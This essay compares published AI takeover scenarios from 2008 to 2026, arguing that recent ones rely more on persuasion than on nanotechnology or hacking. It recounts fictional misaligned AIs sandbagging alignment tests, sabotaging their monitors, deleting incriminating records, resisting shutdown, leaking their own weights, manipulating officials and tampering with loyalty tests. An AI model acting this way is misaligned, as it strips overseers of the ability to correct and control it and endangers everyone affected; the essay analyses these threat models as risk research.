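# Why AI takeover stories of 2024–2026 rely more on persuasion than on nanotechnology or hacking

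## What a takeover story is and how its routes to power can be compared

An AI takeover story is a narrative, meant as a possible future rather than mainly as entertainment, in which an artificial intelligence gains control against human wishes. Researchers and forecasters write such stories, usually to support an argument that advanced AI is dangerous. The AI is nearly always misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In well-known stories from before 2024, it wins by designing molecular machines, getting a laboratory to make proteins for it, or breaking into computers. In several stories from 2024 onwards, it spends much of the plot advising, persuading and recruiting people. Judging how large that change is, and what might explain it, requires a way to compare plots.

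Misalignment is a premise of takeover stories, which begin with an AI that already seeks power and offer little argument for why it would. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review, gives two common reasons for expecting AI goals to clash with human ones: people struggle to specify what they want an AI to do, and almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts misalignment as a real risk but thinks supporters of this kind of reasoning overstate what it proves. He denies that power-seeking follows from first principles.

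### What a story can and cannot show

Writers tell takeover stories for different purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include an extinction scenario in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they explain that some people feel the danger more keenly once they picture a particular path to ruin. They don't offer the scenario as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month account of AI development. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, wrote each period before going on to the next, then discarded the result and repeated the process. They compare the task to the US military's war games over Taiwan and say that it is impossible to get right, but that working through the whole sequence raises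 questions nobody had thought to ask.

Other scenarios exist to test policy. The think tank CFG wrote five for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that officials could try a policy against each. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. Its later scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), is a recommendation. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study that used scenario-writing to explore AI's effects on news, uses a standard division into predictive scenarios, which describe what will happen, explorative ones, which describe what can happen, and normative ones, which describe how to reach a chosen target. Most takeover stories are explorative, though readers often take them for predictions. *AI 2027's author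 returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance.

Readers cannot judge from a takeover story how probable a takeover is. Suppose a plot has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of going as written, given the steps before it. The chance that the whole plot comes true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) accepted this as a fair criticism of the single scenario that dominated discussion at the time, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Sotala responded by listing many separate paths. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disaster that needs several conditions together is no more probable than the least probable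 of them, whereas a disaster that any one of several conditions could cause is at least as probable as the most probable of them. Ten independent paths with a 5% chance each would give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

Real paths to takeover are not independent, however, because they all require an AI that is both capable and misaligned. Listing more paths provides no evidence that anyone will build one. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to see this, since they rest their case on the abstract arguments in the first part of their book and treat the story as an illustration. Amodei goes further and thinks the concern does not need any specific story.

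Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be full of odd details that readers would find hard to believe, so they chose to tell a story that is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They also set it in the near future because that is easier to write. A plot is therefore evidence both of what its writer thinks an AI would do and of what the writer thinks readers will accept. A change in either could explain a move towards persuasion.

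Parts of a story can later be checked against events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also recorded a miss, because the story had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026 and this had apparently not happened. The result is respectable for the early chapters, which cover subjects such as computing power and coding speed, but it is hardly evidence about the takeover at the end.

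### How software gets hands

Every takeover story has to explain how a program, which has no body, comes to control the physical world. Amodei suggests that an AI could steer existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the building of robots. Amodei also doubts that it needs a physical presence, because people already do a great deal for others they have never met. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky asks us to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Karnofsky thinks we should worry about them, and so about AIs in the same position.

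On Karnofsky's assumptions in that essay, the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a thousand times the number of people Google employs. Someone could still switch off the servers, so the AIs in his scenario first acquire property that is safe from shutdown, perhaps by having human allies rent it in their own names, and only then build up weapons and factories.

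Writers have found four main routes from software to power, and most plots combine them.

New physical technology is the most dramatic route to power. The AI invents something humans do not have, arranges for somebody to make the first example, and then relies on its own machines, so it needs people only briefly at the start. The invention may be a cheap weapon or a better robot. In the extreme case it is molecular nanotechnology, which means machines built with every atom in a chosen place, some of them able to copy themselves.

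An AI that hacks into computers can gain resources that already exist, such as money, processing power and other people's drones. It can also use hacking to hide what it is doing. Karnofsky imagines AIs that exploit security holes in their own company's servers so that they appear to be working hard for the company while using its machines as a headquarters.

Engineered disease can kill opponents or frighten them into obedience, but it can't build anything. An AI that killed everyone would still need a way to keep the power stations running. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces one fictional takeover to a short chain in which a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons, builds drones, and human extinction follows. The AI needs the drones because no people would be left to maintain it. Extinction is also a harder goal than control. A scientist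 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that wiping out the species would not be easy. That objection doesn't apply to a story in which the AI only takes control.

The remaining route is to act through people, and it covers at least four different things.

An AI may deceive a single accomplice, such as a technician who mixes the contents of a parcel because a customer tells them a plausible story. The technician doesn't know about the plan and plays no further part in it, and the deception may last only an afternoon.

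Advising a leader takes much longer and may involve no deception. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. In one of Sotala's sample scenarios, Google comes to dominate the world by following such an adviser step by step. The managers defer to the AI because it has been competent, whether or not it is trying to persuade them. An AI could therefore gain power through deference even if its skills of persuasion were ordinary.

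When an AI recruits a group, its helpers know at least roughly who they are working for. Karnofsky's list of recruitment methods includes deception, blackmail and sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. Recruits can hold property, move money and bring in others, but any of them may also tell outsiders about the AI.

Moving mass opinion means changing the views of a large part of a population, through propaganda or millions of separate conversations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, includes the open question of whether a national AI project could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals through "super-persuasion" instead of physical or cyber attack. Superpersuasion (now the usual spelling) is the ability to change people's beliefs or actions far more effectively than the most persuasive humans can. The question concerns a state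 that uses AI, but a misaligned AI could try the same thing for its own ends.

Money and threats are borderline cases of this route. A general who betrays a government under blackmail has clearly been swayed, but a supplier who fills an order at the normal price needs no more swaying than for any other customer.

### The weight of persuasion

None of these ways of using people is new. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributed "cognitive superpowers" to a superintelligence, and Karnofsky's summary of them lists the manipulation of human psychology alongside hacking and advanced weapons. Sotala's 2018 list of dangerous capabilities consisted of social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Persuasion appears in nearly every takeover story, so we learn very little by checking whether a story includes it.

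A better measure is persuasion's weight, meaning how much of the plot depends on it. A reader can judge this by asking how many people the AI must persuade, how long it must keep them persuaded, and whether the takeover would succeed if it could not persuade anyone.

In an invented plot, an AI that plans routes for a shipping firm earns money by trading and rents servers where nobody supervises it. Over two years, it becomes a defence minister's most trusted adviser under a false name, and the minister agrees to put all the country's drones under one command system. The AI then breaks into that system and uses the drones to seize the capital.

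The AI has to persuade only the minister, since the firm that rents out the servers is just doing its normal business, but it has to keep the minister's trust for two years. The three sentences don't say whether the AI could have broken into each drone unit separately. If it could, the minister only saved it some trouble, and persuasion has little weight in the plot despite the two years. If it couldn't, the takeover fails without the minister, and persuasion has a great deal of weight even though only one person is persuaded. A comparison of real stories therefore has to look for the writer's reasons as well as the events, and some writers don't give any.

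Counting people can mislead for the same reason. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a survey of manipulation on the internet, discusses Sotala's argument that an AI could do catastrophic damage by manipulating only a few people in powerful positions. Conversely, an AI that already commands an army may win over a hundred million citizens and gain nothing it needed. Counting pages is no better, because a writer can spend a chapter on a conversation the AI could have skipped. Where the answers conflict, whether the plot would survive without the route matters most, since that comes closest to what "depends" means.

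### Fast and slow takeoff

How much persuasion a plot has room for depends partly on how long takeoff lasts, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test instead, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The two scales do not match. A takeoff of three or four years is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but many writers on AI would call it slow, and the slow takeovers in recent stories mostly last about this long.

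In a fast takeoff, one AI acts alone in a world much like today's. It has only a few days before anyone reacts, too little time to earn a minister's trust, so the writer gives it a faster method, such as an invention or a break-in. Slower progress gives the story more time and more AIs. Scott Alexander worked through several such plots in *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (2023) on the blog Astral Codex Ten. They start from a forecast by Tom Davidson in which people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability. No single model gets far ahead of the rest, AIs from different companies may form factions that bargain with one another, and there may be no moment when any of them "goes rogue". Alexander compares the humans to Native Americans who invited European powers into their own disputes, saw where this led, and still could not coordinate to stop it.

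A faster takeoff could make persuasion easier or harder. A very fast AI could hold a million conversations at once, and a slow takeoff gives people time to notice manipulation and guard against it. But trust and institutional habits take months or years to form, so an AI can rely on them only in a slower story. Forecasters have recently found some reason to favour slower stories. In 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time it takes to retrain an AI with improved methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

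The slowest accounts are harder to fit to the definition of a takeover story. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which human influence over the main systems of society declines as AIs outperform experts in one field after another. The paper contrasts these with older accounts of sudden seizure, and judges the gradual forecasts rather unlikely because of gaps in how they are supposed to unfold. In some gradual accounts, no AI tries to take power. These count as takeover stories only if an AI ends up in control and people did not want it there.

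Newer plots may rely more on persuasion because writers followed the example of chat assistants, which made talking the most familiar thing an AI does. Another possible reason is that AI has entered offices and government, so a story can begin with an AI already present where people make decisions. Writers may also have wanted to avoid speculative physics and arguments with readers about whether the AI's machines could exist. A fourth view is that little has changed, because the AIs in older stories also needed human help and those in newer ones still use weapons, disease or robots to complete the takeover.

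## The earlier stories: molecular machines, a deceived laboratory and hacking

In the best-known early takeover plot, an AI needs about a week and one human helper. The plot comes from Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In a draft ready by August 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that he could find no major earlier work on AI as a global risk.

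### Yudkowsky's protein plot

In the plot, the AI first works out how proteins fold, well enough to design molecules for particular jobs. It emails its designs to laboratories that make molecules to order and post them to customers. It then finds one person online and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get them to mix the contents of the parcels. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can take instructions from outside. The AI uses that machine to build a better one, and repeats this until it has molecular nanotechnology.

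Yudkowsky imagines all this taking about a week from the moment the AI solved the protein problem. He supposes that the AI thinks a million times faster than a person, so a week gives it more than 19,000 years of thought. He doesn't insist on the details, since with that long to think he might find a better way himself. His AI seeks what he calls rapid infrastructure, a means of changing the physical world on a large scale and at a pace that suits the AI. Nanotechnology qualifies because molecular machines work quickly and can copy themselves, since atoms are precise parts in ready supply. If people blocked this path, the AI would look for another.

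Persuasion plays a very small part here. The AI has to influence one person, just long enough for them to receive a parcel and follow some instructions. The laboratory staff fill an order as they would for anyone else. Somebody does have to do the mixing, so it is less obvious whether the takeover would succeed without persuasion. But the AI can simply pay, and a person who follows a stranger's instructions for a fee is more like a supplier than someone who has been won over. Bostrom, who retold the plot in 2014, pointed out that people talk gullible strangers into things online every day. In his reading, only the protein design and the later machine-building take more than human ability. An AI no more persuasive than a mediocre con artist could do the rest.

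Once the machines exist, the AI has no further use for people. Yudkowsky writes that an AI with nanotechnology would not need robot armies, blackmail or subtle economic pressure. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals, including the matter people are made of. People would die without time to react, even if the AI did not hate them.

Yudkowsky (2006) had also considered persuasion. He complained in the draft that the word "intelligence" makes people picture a brilliant professor with no social gifts, so they overlook an AI that might be "superhumanly persuasive" or far better than any human at manipulating social situations. He thought it hardly better to picture Otto von Bismarck, the nineteenth-century statesman, because the whole range from village idiot to Bismarck is a small dot on a scale that begins with the amoeba. The AI in the protein plot presumably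 has this talent too, but it hardly uses it.

The chapter's discussion of what worried humans could do about AI suggests why. Yudkowsky warns there that winning over a majority takes decades, great effort and some luck, and that raising a hundred million dollars is far easier than pushing through a global political change. He means human campaigners, but an AI with a one-week schedule would face a similar problem, because however fast it thinks, the people it wants to convince still read, talk and vote at human speed.

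Yudkowsky distrusted storytellers who announce that AIs will attack with marching robots or cure cancer. He wanted to know how outcomes depend on what people build. He used his own plot mainly as a counterexample to the belief that a program with no body can do little harm. One example is enough to counter that belief, and it works best with few steps and few characters, because each extra person gives a sceptical reader something else to object to.

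Yudkowsky kept telling the story for years. In a version he often used between the chapter and 2022, the AI doesn't bother with money, sends its designs to the laboratories, gets proteins back and mixes them. Several generations of machines follow, the last of them diamondoid, which means made of carbon bonded tightly, as in diamond. This version has no accomplice, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain who physically mixes the proteins. He left the accomplice out and still expected the story to make its point, which is good evidence that the persuasion mattered little to him.

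*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's long list of reasons for expecting attempts to align a very powerful AI to fail, again includes a human helper, who mixes the proteins without knowing that they are dealing with an AI. The final machines are now "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic devices that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. Everyone on Earth then falls dead in the same second. The AI kills them on purpose, whereas in the 2008 chapter people died as a side effect of its other projects. The new machines also need no mine, power station or supplier, so the AI depends on people even less than before.

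Yudkowsky describes this as his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone. He means that a real superintelligence would do at least this well, and probably better, by some method he can't foresee. *Contra EY*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, remarks that Yudkowsky doesn't find the exact method very interesting. Since a lower bound shows which route a writer considers sufficient, rather than which he thinks likely, the prominence of nanotechnology in these plots is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's expectations than it looks.

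Readers still took the machines seriously. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on whether such devices are a real threat or a dead end, describes them as some people's answer to how an AI could be absolutely sure of killing everyone. Another forum post, *For FAI*, calls molecular nanotechnology "a fairly common trope" in accounts of how AIs might rise to power, and criticizes writers for glossing over the physics.

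### Bostrom's superpowers and four phases

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the single plot into a general scheme. It listed six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking power, and attributed a "superpower" to any AI good enough at one of them. Bostrom thought that we could not learn what a future AI could do from an IQ score, even one of several thousand.

| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
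|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human support, talk its keepers into releasing it, sway states and organisations |
| Hacking | Break out of confinement, steal computing power and money, take over infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Create weapons, surveillance systems and the means to settle space |
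| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom decides whether an AI has a superpower by comparing it with others. An AI has the technology research superpower only if it substantially outdoes the rest of civilisation combined. For social manipulation and hacking, he compares the AI with the people it is up against, such as those it wants to influence or the experts guarding a computer system. His idea of social manipulation is therefore close to what writers now call superpersuasion.

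Bostrom had to argue that an AI could manipulate people at all. In 2014, many people imagined a superintelligent machine as a clever nerd, logical and well informed but hopeless with people. Bostrom traced this image to the computers of the time, which were good at calculation but couldn't understand social context, and to the kind of person who worked with them. He answered that an AI able to improve itself could acquire whatever social skills it lacked. He added that an AI that started with only strategy and social manipulation could use them to obtain the remaining powers.

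His takeover scenario has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, human programmers do most of the work on a "seed AI" that can make some improvements to itself. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. Each improvement then helps it make the next, and by the end it has all six superpowers. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a plan, conceals how capable it has become, escapes any confinement and gathers resources. The overt implementation phase starts when it is strong enough to stop hiding. It may strike first, with a weapon it has already secretly spread around the world. If it has nothing to fear from people, it may ignore them and cover the planet with its own power plants and computers within days or weeks, destroying the human habitat.

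Nearly all the persuasion takes place during covert preparation, and Bostrom always gives the AI an alternative to it. If its developers keep it on an isolated computer, it can talk them into connecting it to the internet, or it can hack its way out. When it needs to act in the physical world, it can take over robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to work for it, or buy services with money it has made online.

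Bostrom also says that a single compliant accomplice would probably be enough to get the AI through the covert phase, and he uses Yudkowsky's protein plot as his example. The AI would need the accomplice only until it could build its own machines.

A takeover story would depend entirely on persuasion in one situation, where the AI is on an isolated computer with no flaw it can exploit. It could then get out only by persuading its keepers to release it. Bostrom mentions that confinement would add steps to the protein plot, but then gives his AI hacking as a second way out. Without hacking, a story like this would be about persuasion, even with only two or three people in it.

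The book also describes a takeover through politics, but only in a few lines. Bostrom suggests that an AI might hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets or bias the flow of information instead of inventing a weapon. His only objection is that this may be unnecessarily slow, because machines could work at molecular speed while politics moves at "the slow speed of human minds and bodies". Those few lines would cover most of what the AIs do in recent stories.

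An earlier chapter discusses mass persuasion slightly more fully, but there it is carried out by humans. Bostrom imagines a power so far ahead in technology that it could get other nations to disarm without threats, through an extremely effective propaganda campaign for global unity. He isn't sure there would be a coherent moral objection if the aim were a fair world government that benefited everybody.

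All of these plots assume that intelligence turns into power, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on superpowers, quotes his criticism. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brainpower made humans dominant over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He asks what would follow if a supercomputer were to us as an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants are presumably much smarter than mice, yet mice have done perfectly well.

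The objection is a good one, especially against the step where the AI goes from pure thought to a working machine in a week, because inventing things usually takes experiments as well as ideas. It is much weaker against the step where the AI recruits an accomplice, since ordinary swindlers already do that.

### Branwen's hacking story

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story in which the AI spends most of its time breaking into computers. Although the story is full of jokes, Branwen wrote it to help readers imagine a sudden takeoff that used only known kinds of neural network, and supplied an annotated version with references to research. The headings are one second, one minute, one hour, one day, one week, one month, one year, one decade and one century, and the last three have no text under them.

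A researcher at a fictional technology company starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. At three in the morning, with nobody watching, the model in training unexpectedly becomes much more capable and begins to understand its own situation. It has learned from a text about a power-seeking AI called Clippy, and starts to suspect that it may be an AI of that kind. It realises that if it controlled the computers that calculate its reward, it could give itself far more than it has ever received. The company lets its models practise on live websites, and the model, which now thinks of itself as Clippy, escapes through a badly made one and copies itself to another machine.

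Clippy then has to decide how fast to move. Its best chance is to lie low for years or even decades if nobody has noticed the escape, but if somebody has, it may have only hours, because there is just one copy of it to delete. Clippy chooses to move fast, which Branwen calls the biggest mistake it will ever make. The researcher is in fact still asleep. Branwen evidently thought a patient AI would have better odds, but wrote about an impatient one. A patient Clippy would have had time for the advising and recruiting that fill the plots of later stories.

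Clippy steals several hundred million dollars by exploiting a flaw in a cryptocurrency, and spends the money on rented computing power. Some suppliers won't sell that much to a new customer without talking to someone first, so it invents employees and plays them on video calls. It considers making money honestly, as an outsourcing company or a stock trader, but decides that working with humans would be too inefficient. Using its rented machines, it discovers a flaw in some very common software and installs itself on about a billion devices, so nobody can get rid of it by switching off a computer.

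The plot involves large numbers of people only at this point. Copies of Clippy go onto social media to harass the researchers who have begun studying the outbreak. A copy that writes one reply a second can keep more than 3,600 people busy if each gets an answer once an hour. The copies forge offensive remarks so convincing that employers dismiss the supposed authors. They then radicalise everybody they can reach, tailoring an ideology to each heavy internet user and blackmailing those who are slow to succumb. Clippy builds imitations of presidents and other valuable targets, trained on everything they have written online, and rehearses its deceptions on the imitations.

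A more powerful AI at a national laboratory works out what is happening and tells its overseers to press the emergency button. They don't have the authority to press it, so they begin a second round of checks. Clippy uses hijacked drones to destroy the laboratory in what looks like an environmentalist attack. By the time governments and companies start shutting down parts of the internet, a far more capable successor is ready to replace Clippy. Swarms of tiny machines then dispose of humanity. Branwen dismisses the idea of a single device that can take any molecule apart and instead has many simple machines do the job together.

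Clippy manipulates millions of people, but its takeover depends less on persuasion than that number suggests. The campaign lasts days, not years, and Clippy was already running on a billion devices when the campaign began. The campaign slows down the investigators, but Branwen leaves open whether they could have stopped Clippy without the distraction. The attempt to shut down the internet fails for a separate reason: too many cables, satellites and private networks stay up, while people who have lost their connection fight to get it back.

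The video calls may have mattered more than the whole campaign, though they involved only some sales staff. They helped Clippy get some of the computing power it used to find the software flaw. But it had other sources of computing power, including stolen accounts, resellers and human go-betweens, and would probably have found the flaw a little later without the calls. Persuasion matters more here than in the protein plot, but the takeover doesn't seem to depend on it.

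Clippy also wants something unusual from most of the people it manipulates, which is for them to be distracted, frightened and hostile to one another. It doesn't need their trust, and hardly any of them have to do anything for it. That makes the campaign closer to jamming an enemy's radio than to recruiting a follower, and much easier to keep up for a week than a friendship or a reputation for good advice.

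### Why the AI deals with so few people

Much of what these plots have in common follows from a fast takeoff, which leaves a single AI with no rivals and so no need for allies. Bostrom supported the claim about rivals with the history of six technologies over which the superpowers competed, including the atomic bomb and satellite launches. He found that the nearest competitor was between one month and five years behind. If a takeoff lasts only days, a project with even a one-month lead completes its takeoff before the next project begins one.

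A lead can also be decisive in a slower takeoff. Bostrom gives the example of a project that has a six-month lead and needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. He supposes that the AI takes nine months to reach the crossover point, after which it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader finishes in month 12. Its rival started in month 6 and won't reach the crossover until month 15, so for three months nobody can match the leader. In Bostrom's scheme, a single AI can therefore still act alone when the takeoff lasts about a year. When several projects stay close together, as he expects in a slow takeoff, human supporters become more useful to the AI.

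These AIs also rely on secrecy. Yudkowsky's accomplice doesn't know what is in the parcel, Bostrom's AI pretends to be docile until it is ready, and Clippy has several days before more than a few people suspect that it exists. Every human helper therefore adds a risk of exposure. Bostrom points out that an AI can pursue a secret goal more easily than a human organisation can, because its parts are perfectly loyal and it has no disgruntled employees whom a rival could bribe to inform on it. It would lose some of that advantage by taking on human staff. If it must use a person, it does best with one who knows nothing and whom it needs only briefly, like the helper in the protein plot.

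The AI's pretence of being harmless is closer to hiding than to persuasion. The developers in Bostrom's story already believe that their AI is safe, so it only has to avoid giving them a reason to think otherwise. It may have to do this for months, and the takeover fails if they see through it in time, so a strict reading of the three questions would give this deception more weight than anything the accomplice does. But almost any takeover story, old or new, would need the same pretence, so counting it as persuasion would do little to tell the stories apart.

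Another drawback of power that depends on other people is that they can take it back. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about an AI that only traded shares, but did it so well that it ended up with a large part of the world's wealth. Another answered that the world would close its stock markets for good before it accepted that, and that anyone who still wanted to buy shares would have to turn up in person and sign on paper. The AI's fortune would be worth only as much as people were willing to honour. A minister could likewise withdraw their trust, and a crowd its support. Machines that copy themselves from sunlight and air don't depend on anybody's consent, so a writer who wanted a short plot with no way out for the humans had good reason to choose them.

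## The recent stories and what persuasion does in each

In several stories from 2025 and 2026, the AI depends on people's consent and spends months or years making sure they don't withdraw it.

### Advisers who take control with permission

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and has two endings. In the race ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain relies on an AI, Agent-4, for its research. A weaker AI that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks, almost as if it had been trying to do them badly. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. Worried researchers want to stop. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The humans persuade one another to make the decision that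 dooms them, and Agent-4 has no visible part in the argument.

The AI itself starts persuading people in November 2027. By then Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 can learn from all the company's emails and chat messages, so it knows what evidence would make the committee stop and what would reassure it. The committee never sees the alarming evidence, and it quickly gets reassuring evidence that looks good. Agent-5 also shows the committee what it could do with more freedom, such as running power plants, lobbying the government and attacking Chinese computers without leaving traces. The committee is delighted and lets it go ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that this persuasion is not especially difficult, since the committee had already decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad had happened since.

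By December, leading members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military commanders can talk to Agent-5 directly on video calls with a charismatic avatar, and almost all of them do so for hours every day. Within months, losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Agent-5 explains complicated issues better than any human adviser, but it slants its advice a little. It also brokers favours by hinting to one politician that another might support their plans in return for something.

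Much of Agent-5's influence comes from officials deferring to it because its advice is excellent. By mid-2028 they almost always accept what it recommends. It also convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same case about America in Beijing.

Both countries then set up special economic zones with very few regulations. Agent-5 directs the building of robot factories there, instructing human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers come for the pay. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the arms race and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both nations. But the AIs have made their own deal with each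 other, and Consensus-1 inherits both AIs' misaligned goals. In 2030 it gets permission to expand into areas where people live. About three months later it releases a dozen engineered diseases, which spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors.

Persuasion matters far more here than in any of the older plots. Agent-5 wins over a committee, then most senior officials in the US government, and AIs keep people's trust for about two and a half years. But the crucial period is much shorter, because Kokotajlo and colleagues think humans last had a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, only weeks after Agent-5 started trying to persuade the committee. Agent-5 could perhaps have carried out an open coup at that point, but people could probably still have switched it off. Persuasion makes its takeover almost certain to succeed. Kokotajlo and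 colleagues say the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of an ordinary corporate lobbyist, so it doesn't depend on superpersuasion.

Hacking plays a secondary role, in that Agent-5 has sabotaged the system meant to monitor it. Disease kills the people, and the AI no longer needs human workers because it has robots.

Six months later, Alex Kastner used the same setting with a different villain in AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025). OpenBrain's chief executive secretly trains the AIs, and they have exactly the goals he gives them. This is a human takeover, but Kastner points out that an outsider could hardly distinguish it from one in which the AI exploits the chief executive and later turns on him. The story is therefore useful for comparing routes to power.

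The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside once it understands how powerful AI has become. He pretends to hunt for spies so that a few submissive employees will give him the access he needs, and copies of an AI then retrain the company's models to be loyal to him. The AIs do most of the later persuading. When members of the oversight committee think about grabbing more power, Agent-4 exaggerates the risks until they drop the idea. Agent-5 lobbies the government to merge all American AI projects into one, supposedly to stay ahead of China, which removes his competitors.

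By late 2028, ambitious people everywhere have Agent-5 write their speeches and tell them what to post. It does this better for the chief executive and his allies, and sometimes sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also adjusts social media feeds so that people see more good news about him. A politician close to him wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive then gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him. Kastner compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who held real power in Japan while an emperor kept the title.

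Hacking matters twice in this plot, and biology plays no part. Rival companies insist on testing Agent-5 for hidden loyalties, and it tampers with their tests. Later the Pentagon asks it to create AIs for autonomous weapons, and it leaves secret flaws in the code.

Kastner's draft had a military coup, which the published story replaces with the slow rise of an adviser. The chief executive could probably still use the flaws in the weapons to seize power by force, but he already has nearly everything a coup would bring him, so Kastner asks, "why bother?" Kastner may have dropped the coup without thinking it much less likely. When posting the story on a forum, Kastner called it one of a few plausible stories that seemed about equally likely.

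Persuasion seems to deserve high weight in the chief executive's case, though this is hard to judge. Kastner writes that the chief executive has reached "an essentially winning position" by August 2027, when the secret retraining is complete, and most of the persuading comes after that. He also has the weapons to fall back on, but the armed forces must first trust Agent-5 enough to let it work on them. His final position also consists almost entirely of other people going along with him: the President defers to him, Congress reverses itself when he asks, and foreign diplomats approach him first. Without persuasion, the story would have to give him a different kind of power.

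### Winning over foreign governments

Agent-5 has people who listen to it from the start, because the company that built it wants its advice. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI loses those listeners and has to find others. Steven Veld, the scenario's main author, started from *AI 2027* and made two large changes. OpenBrain now leads its two strongest American rivals by only a month, and Agent-4 fights back when people move to shut it down. In the gentler ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 let people shut it down, which Kokotajlo, commenting on Veld's scenario, admits was a flaw.

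Veld also lists smaller changes, including that AI's "persuasive and manipulative abilities play a larger role". Because Veld built this assumption into the scenario from the start, the fact that persuasion achieves a lot in the plot is not evidence that it would do so in reality.

Agent-4 prepares for trouble by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. In China it forms a secret alliance with the leading Chinese AI, Deep-1, which is also misaligned. After whistleblowing prompts an American government investigation, officials ask Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has removed the most damaging evidence from its records, and it persuades the human experts to doubt the verdict by pointing out anything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. The President orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway.

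By then, Deep-1 has encouraged Chinese experts to think that the Americans condemned Agent-4 because it wouldn't serve their ambitions. China freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 first sends itself to a few cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. It is free but has very little computing power, so it decides to get more from governments.

In November 2027, Agent-4 arranges for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to leak onto public websites. Any country with enough computers can now run it. It then writes to political leaders in several dozen nations, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust America even less, since America is building a superintelligence that could dominate all of them within a year.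 It says that if they host it, they can watch everything it does and switch it off whenever they like. It also tells leaders who might be tempted that it could help them personally.

The message is clever because a leader can act on it without thinking Agent-4 is honest. They only have to believe that living under American control would be worse. America and China have strong AIs of their own and can do without Agent-4, but most countries have nothing comparable and fear being left behind. Some of what Agent-4 tells these countries is also true.

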